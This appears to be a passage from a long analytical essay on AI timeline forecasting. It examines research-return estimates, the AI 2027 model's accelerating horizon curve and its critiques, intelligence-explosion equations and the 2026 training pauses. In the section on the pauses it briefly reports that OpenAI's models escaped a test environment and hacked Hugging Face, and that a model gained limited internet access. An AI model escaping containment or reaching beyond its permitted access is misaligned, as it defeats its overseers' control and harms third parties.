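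One reason to doubt the first result is that adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw computation were the right measure. Outside evidence also favours near-frontier experiments as the measure. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are the ones that take the most computation to find and test.

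The second result has weaker data, however. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation at each company, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the estimate for such experiments includes no measurement of how many there were. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computation for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one rather than one to three, although the two sources may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

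Whitfill and Wu, who are among Cunningham's co-authors, call these findings inconclusive in their joint paper. Other modellers leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI can replace human researchers but sets aside the computation needed for experiments. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore apply only if experiments don't become the bottleneck.

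### What one point of capability has to buy

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking how much a more capable AI system adds to research at present. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without more staff or chips, if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

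They set the first term to 1, on the grounds that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. The last term is 6.5, the number of points a system gains when its training computation increases 2.7-fold (one unit on the natural log scale). The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Raising the index by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. With a return of 1, finding them takes about 15% more research effort. If the new system raises research effort by at least that much, the increase is enough to reach the next point. Otherwise, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires, and progress depends on growth in staff and chips.

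For the comparison figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would require a nearly twelvefold gain.

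| Figure | What it assumes | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year | An estimate from 2024, for the first stage of training only, still holds for AI development as a whole | Computation used to train systems released since 2024 |
| Research effort triples each year | Staff and experiments still account for nearly all of it, and the cost of running AI researchers is small | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and running AI |
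| 6.5 index points | Better algorithms help as much as the same increase in training computation | Efficiency gains measured at several scales |
| Fourfold productivity | Engineers judge their own speed correctly, and engineering represents all research | Randomised trials with successive AI systems |
| 16 index points | The system the engineers had used scores about the same as Opus 4.8 | A score for that system |

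Small changes to the first two rows can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, which counts every stage of development and puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. Using it would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year rather than threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

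The 6.5 is the best-measured term, but it comes from comparing systems with different amounts of training computation, and algorithms may not help equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the first stage of training grew 1.5-fold a year for small systems and 2.5-fold for the largest. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips would gain less than 6.5 points from them, and the threshold would be higher. They describe an extreme case in which progress on fixed chips stops. They add that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale only because they were scaling up, and that a company short of chips might look for a different kind.

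The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point over 16 points. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. One estimate attributes a third of training costs to salaries. If labour has that weight in research, making it four times as productive raises research effort by only about 59%, or 3% per point. The engineers were reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8 (the mismatch in the last row), but this matters less because each point of difference between the two systems would change the 9% by only about half a percentage point.

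A more serious weakness is that the 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on what the next point adds now. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero, the latest point would have added about twice the average, roughly 17%, which is above the threshold. With the 3% average, it would have added only about 6%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calibration is therefore some evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average over this period, but only weak evidence about the present.

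AI companies could narrow this uncertainty without revealing how their systems work. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much these companies spend on running AI for research, which is the least known quantity. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computation. That would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would bear more directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two results than data on past purchases do.

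In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Contributors to the project estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from one run on one small problem. If larger projects show the same pattern, running more copies of current systems will do little to strengthen the loop, and the gain per index point will depend on whether newer systems find improvements that these agents missed.

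## Whether the equations hold over the range used

A timeline model's data usually stop well short of its milestone, so the forecast depends on the model's equation holding beyond the data. Equations that fit the same data about equally well can give dates years apart. In 2025 this problem led to a public dispute about the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027.

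### A horizon that becomes infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic's method, the simpler of the model's two, extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes in early 2025 and stops at Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months or Lifland's of 10 years. Both forecasters gave a little under half of the probability to a constant doubling time, and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

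If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. Adding these up gives

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 10T. The forecasters' central value for T was 4.5 months, so the limit is 45 months. If we count from April 2025, when they published the model, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

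The best-known criticism of this curve came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The write-up of the model had described the curve only in words, so titotal worked out the equation. With t in months, it is

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. For any later date the bracket is negative, and the formula gives a complex number instead of a horizon. titotal accepts that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation before then, but asks for strong evidence that this one is.

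One reason for suspicion is that the limit, 10T, depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. A Reddit user tested this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The next table shows how this can happen. It uses the central doubling time of 4.5 months and leaves out AI's help with research, which the model adds separately.

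| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Constant | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | 10% shorter each time | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Constant | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10% shorter each time | 44.6 | 44.8 |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the constant-doubling dates by more than 13 years, but the accelerating ones by only 15 and 8 months. The early peak in the Reddit user's test presumably came from accelerating runs with a short sampled doubling time, and the late median from the other runs.

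Lifland and his colleagues replied that it makes no sense to change the starting horizon alone, because they think the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. An AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes, and each earlier doubling should take longer than the next. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take 4.5/0.9^35.8, or about 196 months, and an infinite horizon would be 163 years away.

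This answers the 15-nanosecond test well. But the limit depends entirely on the present doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. The forecasters gave the doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the limit between 25 and 90 months. They fixed the rate of shortening at 10% in every run, although 5% would have doubled the limit to 90 months and 20% would have halved it.

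### The case for acceleration

One of the original write-up's four arguments for faster-than-exponential growth was that companies had begun to release systems sooner after training them. OpenAI had reportedly held GPT-4 for seven months, while xAI released Grok 3 after one month. But titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion. METR dates each system by its public release, so if companies held the older systems back for longer, the real gaps between systems were longer than METR's chart shows, and progress was slower. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

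Another argument for continued acceleration was that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. But the recent speed-up could also be a one-time gain, as METR had warned, or a move to a faster constant rate. Lifland and his colleagues now agree that the speed-up is weak evidence that acceleration will continue.

The write-up also suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy for AI as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings in task length, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess matches the 10% figure. titotal doubts the guess, though neither side had measurements. titotal's reasons are that an amateur can often do a one-week job by following tutorials, whereas a one-year job may need someone with years of experience, and that AI has fewer examples of long jobs to learn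 from.

The remaining argument, which Lifland and his colleagues have since developed, is about infinite horizons. Suppose an AI codes so much better than people that its success rate never falls below 80%, however long the task would take a person. Its 80% horizon is then infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Kwa, in his list of limitations for METR, also thinks there is a good argument for this.

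The argument leaves open when the acceleration begins and how strong it is. It would hold equally well if horizons doubled at a constant rate until they reached a year and their growth accelerated only then, which would be too late to affect Jurkovic's date. The claim that the curve accelerates by 10% per doubling from 15 minutes onwards is much more specific.

Lifland later checked the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how hard it would be to double the horizon at different lengths, without looking at what his answers would imply for the equation. He expected acceleration to become substantial once horizons reached somewhere between weeks and months, because long projects depend more on planning and correcting mistakes. He thinks these skills carry over between long tasks better than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need. By his estimates, the equation accelerates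 too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he found no better equation that was as simple.

### What the measurements can tell apart

More measurements might help us choose between the two curves. The next table shows what each curve predicts for the 80% horizon, again assuming AI does not help with research.

| Date | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
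|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 70 minutes | 78 minutes |
| November 2026 | 4.7 hours | 9.2 hours |
| October 2027 | 25 hours | 344 hours |
| April 2028 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| January 2029 | 256 hours | Infinite |

Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes, which is close to both curves' predictions for February 2026, although METR had changed its tasks since the 15-minute measurement. The curves take 19 months to differ by a factor of two, and METR's error bars have usually been at least that wide. The curves become easy to tell apart in 2027 and 2028, but the accelerating curve also reaches the two thresholds in those years, so the forecast will have lost much of its value by the time the data clearly support one curve.

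In 2025 METR's chart had only 11 points. titotal fitted the accelerating equation to them and got 8.4% per doubling instead of 10%. That fit gives an infinite horizon by 2030. A gentler curve with the same number of parameters fitted equally well but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

titotal made the same point more broadly by drawing six curves, each with a plausible reason for the points it missed. Five reach Jurkovic's threshold between mid-2026 and 2031. The sixth, an S-shaped curve, levels off at 10 hours and never reaches it. The steepest curves have since failed. One was the model's own accelerating curve at Jurkovic's central settings, with AI's help included. It predicted a 1.5-month horizon in mid-2026, but in autumn 2026 even the 50% horizon was only about a work week. This rules out that combination of settings, but not acceleration in general.

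A forecaster can also test an equation by running it backwards and comparing the result with the past. In the AI 2027 model, a multiplier represents how much AI speeds up research. At Lifland's settings, it rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The multiplier applies to every run, so even the "exponential" runs accelerate. titotal ran it backwards and got about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools had slowed research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

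The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between 1.1 and 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of the two multipliers, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains over having no AI, 0.1 and 7.5, and add it to 1, which gives 1.87. Both versions have the same start and end points and look reasonable, but the correction moved the median date nine months later.

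After the correction, the accelerating curve fitted the older horizons much better and the constant-doubling curve fitted them worse. Lifland attributes the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. He also gives the oldest horizons little weight, because METR measured them on a different kind of task.

The model's other method, which its makers preferred, raised a similar problem. It began by forecasting scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering, with an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set the curve's ceiling at 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best human. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the best fit implied that AI had nearly reached it already. Lifland replied that this fit couldn't be right, because it put the maximum at 0.5 and METR's reference solutions score 1.0. His objection is reasonable, but it relies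 on knowledge about the test rather than on the trend. Before an S-curve starts to bend, the trend contains almost no information about where it will level off. The forecasters also adjusted the resulting dates by judgement before putting them into the simulation, and they dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

Comparing new results with a forecast tests the model only if the model produced the forecast. The *AI 2027* website showed an accelerating horizon curve, and Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander cited new AI systems that landed near it as modest support for their prediction. titotal found that no version of the model had produced the curve, and Lifland agreed that it didn't represent a typical run. However, the curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run did, so a comparison with the real model would have looked more favourable.

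### The same choice in the newer model

Lifland and his colleagues paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for the errors they had found. Lifland's team corrected the errors and made a few improvements of its own, which moved the horizon method's median, at Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

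A June 2025 version also varied the 10% between runs and let acceleration begin at a randomly chosen horizon, so about 90% of runs eventually accelerated. titotal saw no reason for the delayed start. Lifland answered that the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. He thinks going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, but the comparison is less clear for days and weeks.

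The AI Futures Model, released that December, keeps the same equation but measures progress in effective compute rather than months. Its key parameter is the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. If the next doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow by one order of magnitude, or tenfold, the doubling after that requires d orders of magnitude, and the one after that d². Growth in this sense is exponential when d is 1, faster than exponential when d is below 1, and slower when d is above 1. The old 10% rule corresponds to a d of 0.9, and Lifland's central estimate for the new model is 0.92.

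Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 10-year one takes 10.7 doublings. If the first doubling requires one order of magnitude, all 10.7 require 4.5 orders of magnitude when d is 0.8, 7.4 when it is 0.92, 10.7 when it is 1 and 17.7 when it is 1.1. The later orders of magnitude also take longer to obtain, because growth in computation slows in the model.

Kwa writes in the list for METR that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

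Making the shape of the curve a parameter is an improvement, because each run of the simulation can draw a different shape. But in all of these shapes, each doubling is harder or easier than the last by the same percentage. No single value of d describes a trend that stays exponential up to a horizon of one month and then accelerates, or one that speeds up for a while and then settles at a faster constant rate.

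### When a power law decides the answer

Infinite values also appear in models of AI improving AI. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that they can result from the choice of equation. He starts from a general rule, A' = f(A), in which the speed of progress depends on the present level of A, whatever the modeller has chosen A to measure. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time to rise from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

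time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f stays positive and the integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. If the integral is infinite, A can grow without limit but remains finite on every date.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at rate f(A). If f(A) = A, growth is exponential, and every tenfold increase takes the same 2.3 units of time, so A never reaches infinity. If f(A) = A^1.1, A reaches infinity after 10 units of time. A also reaches infinity in finite time for any other power above 1, and it does so sooner when the power is higher.

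Many economists use a power law because one exponent can represent slowing, steady and accelerating growth. But a power law can't represent growth that is faster than exponential and has no asymptote. If f(A) = A log A, for example, A grows faster than any exponential, but the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A), which rises without limit as A does, so there is no asymptote. With a power law, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote, so when a modeller finds an exponent above 1, the asymptote comes from the choice of equation and not from the data.

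The accelerating curve in the AI 2027 model is a power law of this kind, although AI 2027 describes it in terms of doublings. When each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, the growth rate rises by 11% every time the horizon doubles. This is equivalent to f(H) = k × H^1.15, where H is the horizon and k is a constant. The curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months because the exponent is above 1.

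Measuring the exponent more carefully won't settle whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. A researcher might find that a 1% rise in A speeds up progress by 1.1%. This is true at every level of A if the rate of progress is A^1.1, but it is also true near A = 22,000 if the rate is A log A. Only the first equation reaches infinity in finite time. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about how the rate depends on A, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion of this kind. He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for it, and suggests tracking how the exponent changes.

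Ord acknowledges that the gap between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow. In his example of growth within that gap, each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, A, because they learn a little from one another. Progress then follows A log A. But even mild duplication of work, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, could move growth out of the gap. He would regard the case as little more than a footnote if the equations didn't also leave out the time that improvements take.

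### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation A' = f(A) assumes that each gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

If every loop takes six months, a company completes only ten in five years. Each loop makes a finite improvement, so AI's ability is still finite after five years. With f(A) = A², the continuous equation reaches infinity in a finite time, but if the company adds A² once per loop, growth is extremely fast and never becomes infinite.

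An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the loops have to keep getting shorter. If they take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total is two years. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the loops still shrink towards zero. Ord proves that this kind of model has an asymptote exactly when the loop times have a finite sum and A grows without limit. If the loops shorten fast enough, even small and diminishing gains in A can produce one.

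A falling doubling time, like the one in the AI 2027 curve, doesn't show that the loop is getting shorter. If each pass through the loop takes six months, and successive passes multiply ability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. It can fall towards zero in this way without producing an asymptote.

The loops that improve AI take very different amounts of time. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades and that designing better training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying system stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the whole process without limit.

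A minimum loop time rules out infinitely many loops in a finite time, but the acceleration can still be very fast. Suppose the first loop takes six months and each one takes 10% less time than the last. Without a minimum, the company completes infinitely many loops in 60 months. If no loop can take less than a month, it completes 17 in the first 50 months and ten more by month 60. If each loop doubles A, then A still grows by a factor of about 134 million over the 60 months.

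Ord thinks growth might begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate while AI shortens the research loop, continue as a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and then level off. An equation with an asymptote might describe the accelerating phase well, but a forecaster who fits it to that phase and extends it past the phase's end would date later milestones too early.

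### Whether small errors in the equations can ruin a forecast

A forecaster might accept that a model's equations are slightly wrong and still expect its probabilities to be roughly right. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this is unsafe when the equations are nonlinear, meaning that effects aren't simply proportional to their causes. They use the example of fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster believes that next week's value will be

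4r(1 − r)

The true rule has a small extra part:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. The difference is largest when r is about 0.853, where the forecaster predicts 0.500 and the true value is 0.495.

Nobody can count the fish exactly, so Frigg and colleagues started from 1,024 slightly different values of r and ran each through both rules. With the true rule, the spread of results gave sensible probabilities even though the exact number of fish was unpredictable. The forecaster's spread overlapped it fairly well after two and four weeks but not at all after eight, so the forecaster would have been confident of the wrong outcomes.

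Frigg and colleagues claim that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its ability to give probabilities that people can act on. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until it ruins a forecast.

*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), by the philosopher Eric Winsberg and his co-authors, grants that a small structural error can destroy a forecast in some cases, but denies that anyone has shown this to be typical of nonlinear models, and asks for evidence about each model. Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. Their claim is about structurally unstable models, which roughly means models whose behaviour can change completely after a small change in the equations. This makes the claim easier to defend, but somebody still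 has to show that a particular model is unstable in this way.

The pond is a poor guide to most timeline models. Its population rises and crashes from week to week, which multiplies small errors quickly, while the quantities in timeline models mostly just rise. Changing the equation in AI 2027 shifts the dates for Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds but doesn't make them meaningless. The two curves' dates differ by only 16 months for Jurkovic's threshold and by three years for Lifland's, even though one curve's horizon is about 155 times as long as the other's by April 2028.

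Feedback models are more fragile when the exponent is close to 1, because an exponent of 0.99 gives no asymptote and one of 1.01 does. The two curves stay close together for a long time, but they differ greatly when the forecast extends over many orders of magnitude, as forecasts of superintelligence often do. Drawing the exponent at random covers values on both sides of 1, but not equations that aren't power laws. A modeller can include some of those too, as Lifland and Jurkovic did when they mixed different horizon curves, but then has to decide how probable each one is, which is hard to judge from the data so far.

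## What the model leaves out

A model can have well-chosen variables, good data and a sound equation and still give the wrong date because something outside the model changes. The completeness premise is that this won't happen. No forecaster can include everything, so the useful questions are why a factor is missing and how far it could move the date.

### Gaps, frozen trends and surprises

Modellers knowingly leave out some factors. The AI Futures Model has no term for the supply of training data, so a data shortage would make its dates too early. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the good public text written by people some time between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows whether text generated by AI can fully replace it. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite research suggesting that better algorithms mostly make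 the same data go further, in which case a shortage would matter less. The AI Futures Model also leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips. If AI sped up chip development, the model's later dates would be too late.

A modeller can add a rough term for something the model is known to leave out. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project added one for chips in August 2026. In each simulated run, he capped the time between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He drew the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no cap, and shortened any run that exceeded it. The four values are guesses, but stating them lets critics challenge them.

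Other factors are in the model only as trends that the modeller expects to continue. The AI Futures Model uses projections of growth in computation and staff that the team last updated in December 2025, and Halstead now expects more spending on AI than he did then. The horizon formula has similar trends built into its doubling time. A forecaster can try other growth rates for these factors and see how far the date moves.

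A factor can also go unnoticed in a trend until it becomes scarce. Halstead gives the example of AI systems reasoning soundly and doing what people want. Their failures to do so already reduce how much AI speeds up engineers, so the measured speed-up already reflects them. But if technical skill improves faster than trustworthiness, and engineers need both, the speed-up will grow more slowly than past measurements suggest.

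A model leaves out whatever its builders haven't thought of. Until recently, the AI Futures Model assumed that better algorithms take effect immediately, but a company has to train a new system before it benefits from them. Adding the training time somewhat slowed simulated progress after the automated coder. The team mentions the change in a note to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and adds that it may have missed similar things.

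The same revision replaced an approximation that treated the current rate of progress as if people were achieving it without AI's help. Suppose the horizon doubles three times in a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude, 0.2 of which comes from AI's help. Each order of magnitude then brings 2.5 doublings. A modeller who overlooks AI's help divides the three doublings by 1.0 instead of 1.2 and gets 3. Using that figure in a forecast that does include AI's help gives 3.6 doublings a year instead of 3, so the forecast date is too early. The error would have been tiny when AI contributed almost nothing to research, but it grew as AI improved. Forecasters can only allow for similar, undiscovered omissions in their final view.

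### If computation grows more slowly

Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit how fast AI companies add computation. The effect on the running example depends on how much of the horizon's growth comes from computation. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI are a 3.7-fold yearly increase in computation and a threefold increase in efficiency, which are about equal on a logarithmic scale. The next table therefore assumes that each accounts for half of the doublings.

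It also assumes that the slowdown starts in January 2027. Under the formula, the horizon will by then have completed 2.55 of the 3.80 doublings needed to reach one month, so 1.25 remain. If computation grows 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, it contributes half as many doublings. The horizon then grows at three quarters of its old rate, and the doubling time rises from 131 days to 175.

| From January 2027 | Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
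|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Computation grows 1.9-fold a year | 175 days | August 2027 | April 2029 |
| Computation stops growing | 262 days | November 2027 | June 2030 |
| Computation stops growing and algorithms improve half as fast | 524 days | October 2028 | December 2033 |

The last row allows for the possibility that researchers without new chips for experiments find better algorithms more slowly.

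Even a complete stop in computation growth delays the one-month horizon by only five months, because little of the distance to it remains. It delays the one-year horizon by 21 months, or by more than five years if algorithmic progress slows too. The near dates might move even less, since a company that buys fewer chips in January would release weaker systems only some months later.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

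Governments and companies can also choose to slow AI development. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stated that its forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for other kinds of slowdown, but some of its members had assumed there would be none. They now think a conditional forecast is more informative than one that includes their guesses about policy.

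That is reasonable, because readers who know more about politics than about AI can then add their own view of what governments will do. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, for a different reason. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance, so forecasters should estimate how timelines differ under different policies.

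But anyone who wants to know when AI will actually reach a milestone needs a further premise about what people will decide. For a milestone such as the automated coder, the calculation is

chance by 2030 = chance that it is feasible by 2030 × chance that nobody delays it past 2030, if it is feasible by then

Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if only technical limits hold it back. A reader who sees a 25% chance that a deliberate slowdown would delay it past that date should lower the 60% to 45%.

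The 25% has to be the chance of a delay in a world where AI is advancing quickly. That chance is probably higher than the overall chance of a delay, because rapid progress makes people want to slow down. Someone who estimates the chances of rapid progress and of no delay separately, then multiplies them, will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of an early date.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies broke this condition several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models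 after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the longest delay on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by then.

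If all AI progress had stopped during OpenAI's two halts, which lasted 25 days in total, the date in the running example would move from mid-June 2027 to early July. A six-week stop would move it to late July. The horizon at any given time would then be 20% shorter than without the stop, a difference far too small to see on METR's chart. If Anthropic is improving its systems at nearly twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates with great uncertainty, it would return to its earlier trend in little more than six weeks after such a stop.

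The true effect of these halts is probably even smaller. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The horizon trend also follows the leading system, whichever company makes it, and Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But some of the slowdown continues after a halt ends. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring.

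Waiting after every new model lengthens the doubling time, so the effect grows with the distance to the milestone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, also wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches.

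If a new frontier model appeared every four months and all progress stopped during each wait, 14-day waits starting in January 2027 would raise the doubling time to 146 days and delay the one-month horizon by about three weeks. 90-day waits would raise the doubling time to 228 days, delaying the one-month horizon to October 2027 and the one-year horizon from September 2028 to January 2030. These delays are upper limits because people and older models would keep working during the waits.

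Holding back a finished system makes METR's trend look slower for a while, because the trend is based on release dates. It doesn't change when a capable system first exists inside a company, so forecasts of that date are unaffected. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Tech Trenches relays Amodei's statement that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June.

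Outsiders can't verify most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and lying to them carries legal risk. But outsiders don't know how fast a company could have gone, so they can't easily tell how far it fell short of the condition of fastest feasible progress.

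The pauses so far barely shift a forecast date in 2027. They matter more as evidence that companies will accept some delay for safety, which makes a longer slowdown more plausible than it was a year ago. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### When a forecast changes what happens

Forecasts can affect when AGI arrives by influencing people's choices, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A forecast of early AGI may bring it closer by attracting money and staff, or it may persuade a government to regulate, which could delay it. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he objects to thinking of them as dice with fixed odds because people's choices affect the risks.

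Their example of a forecast that helped make itself true is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and companies knew they would lose ground if they didn't keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, but the project is trying to bring one about. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, since he thinks it will take many years to make the risks very small. If governments followed this advice, the project's dates could pass without AGI even if its forecasts had been right about what was feasible. Stating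 the condition keeps people from wrongly counting such forecasts as failures, but it also means that nobody could check them against the actual date if a slowdown happened.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a related problem with the models governments used to compare economic policies. Past data might show that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages and prices to match, and unemployment might not fall. The relation in the data depended on how people behaved under the earlier policy, so it was a poor guide to the effects of a new one.

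The growth of computation for AI likewise reflects what companies chose to do while the law hardly restricted them. If a government cap stopped that growth, algorithms might keep improving at the old rate, as in one row of the table above, or at half that rate, as in another. Past data can't show which is closer to the truth, because the leading companies have never worked under a cap. A rule that applied above some level of capability could also lead them to build systems just below that level.

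Lucas's remedy was to model things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as what people want and what technology allows. A policy change probably doesn't affect how much a given system improves with ten times the computation, but it does affect how quickly companies buy computation. The AI Futures Model now simulates the leading company's training runs, which lets the team estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the computation available. This helps with the technical side, but the team still largely has to guess how companies would respond to the policy.

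### Which omissions count

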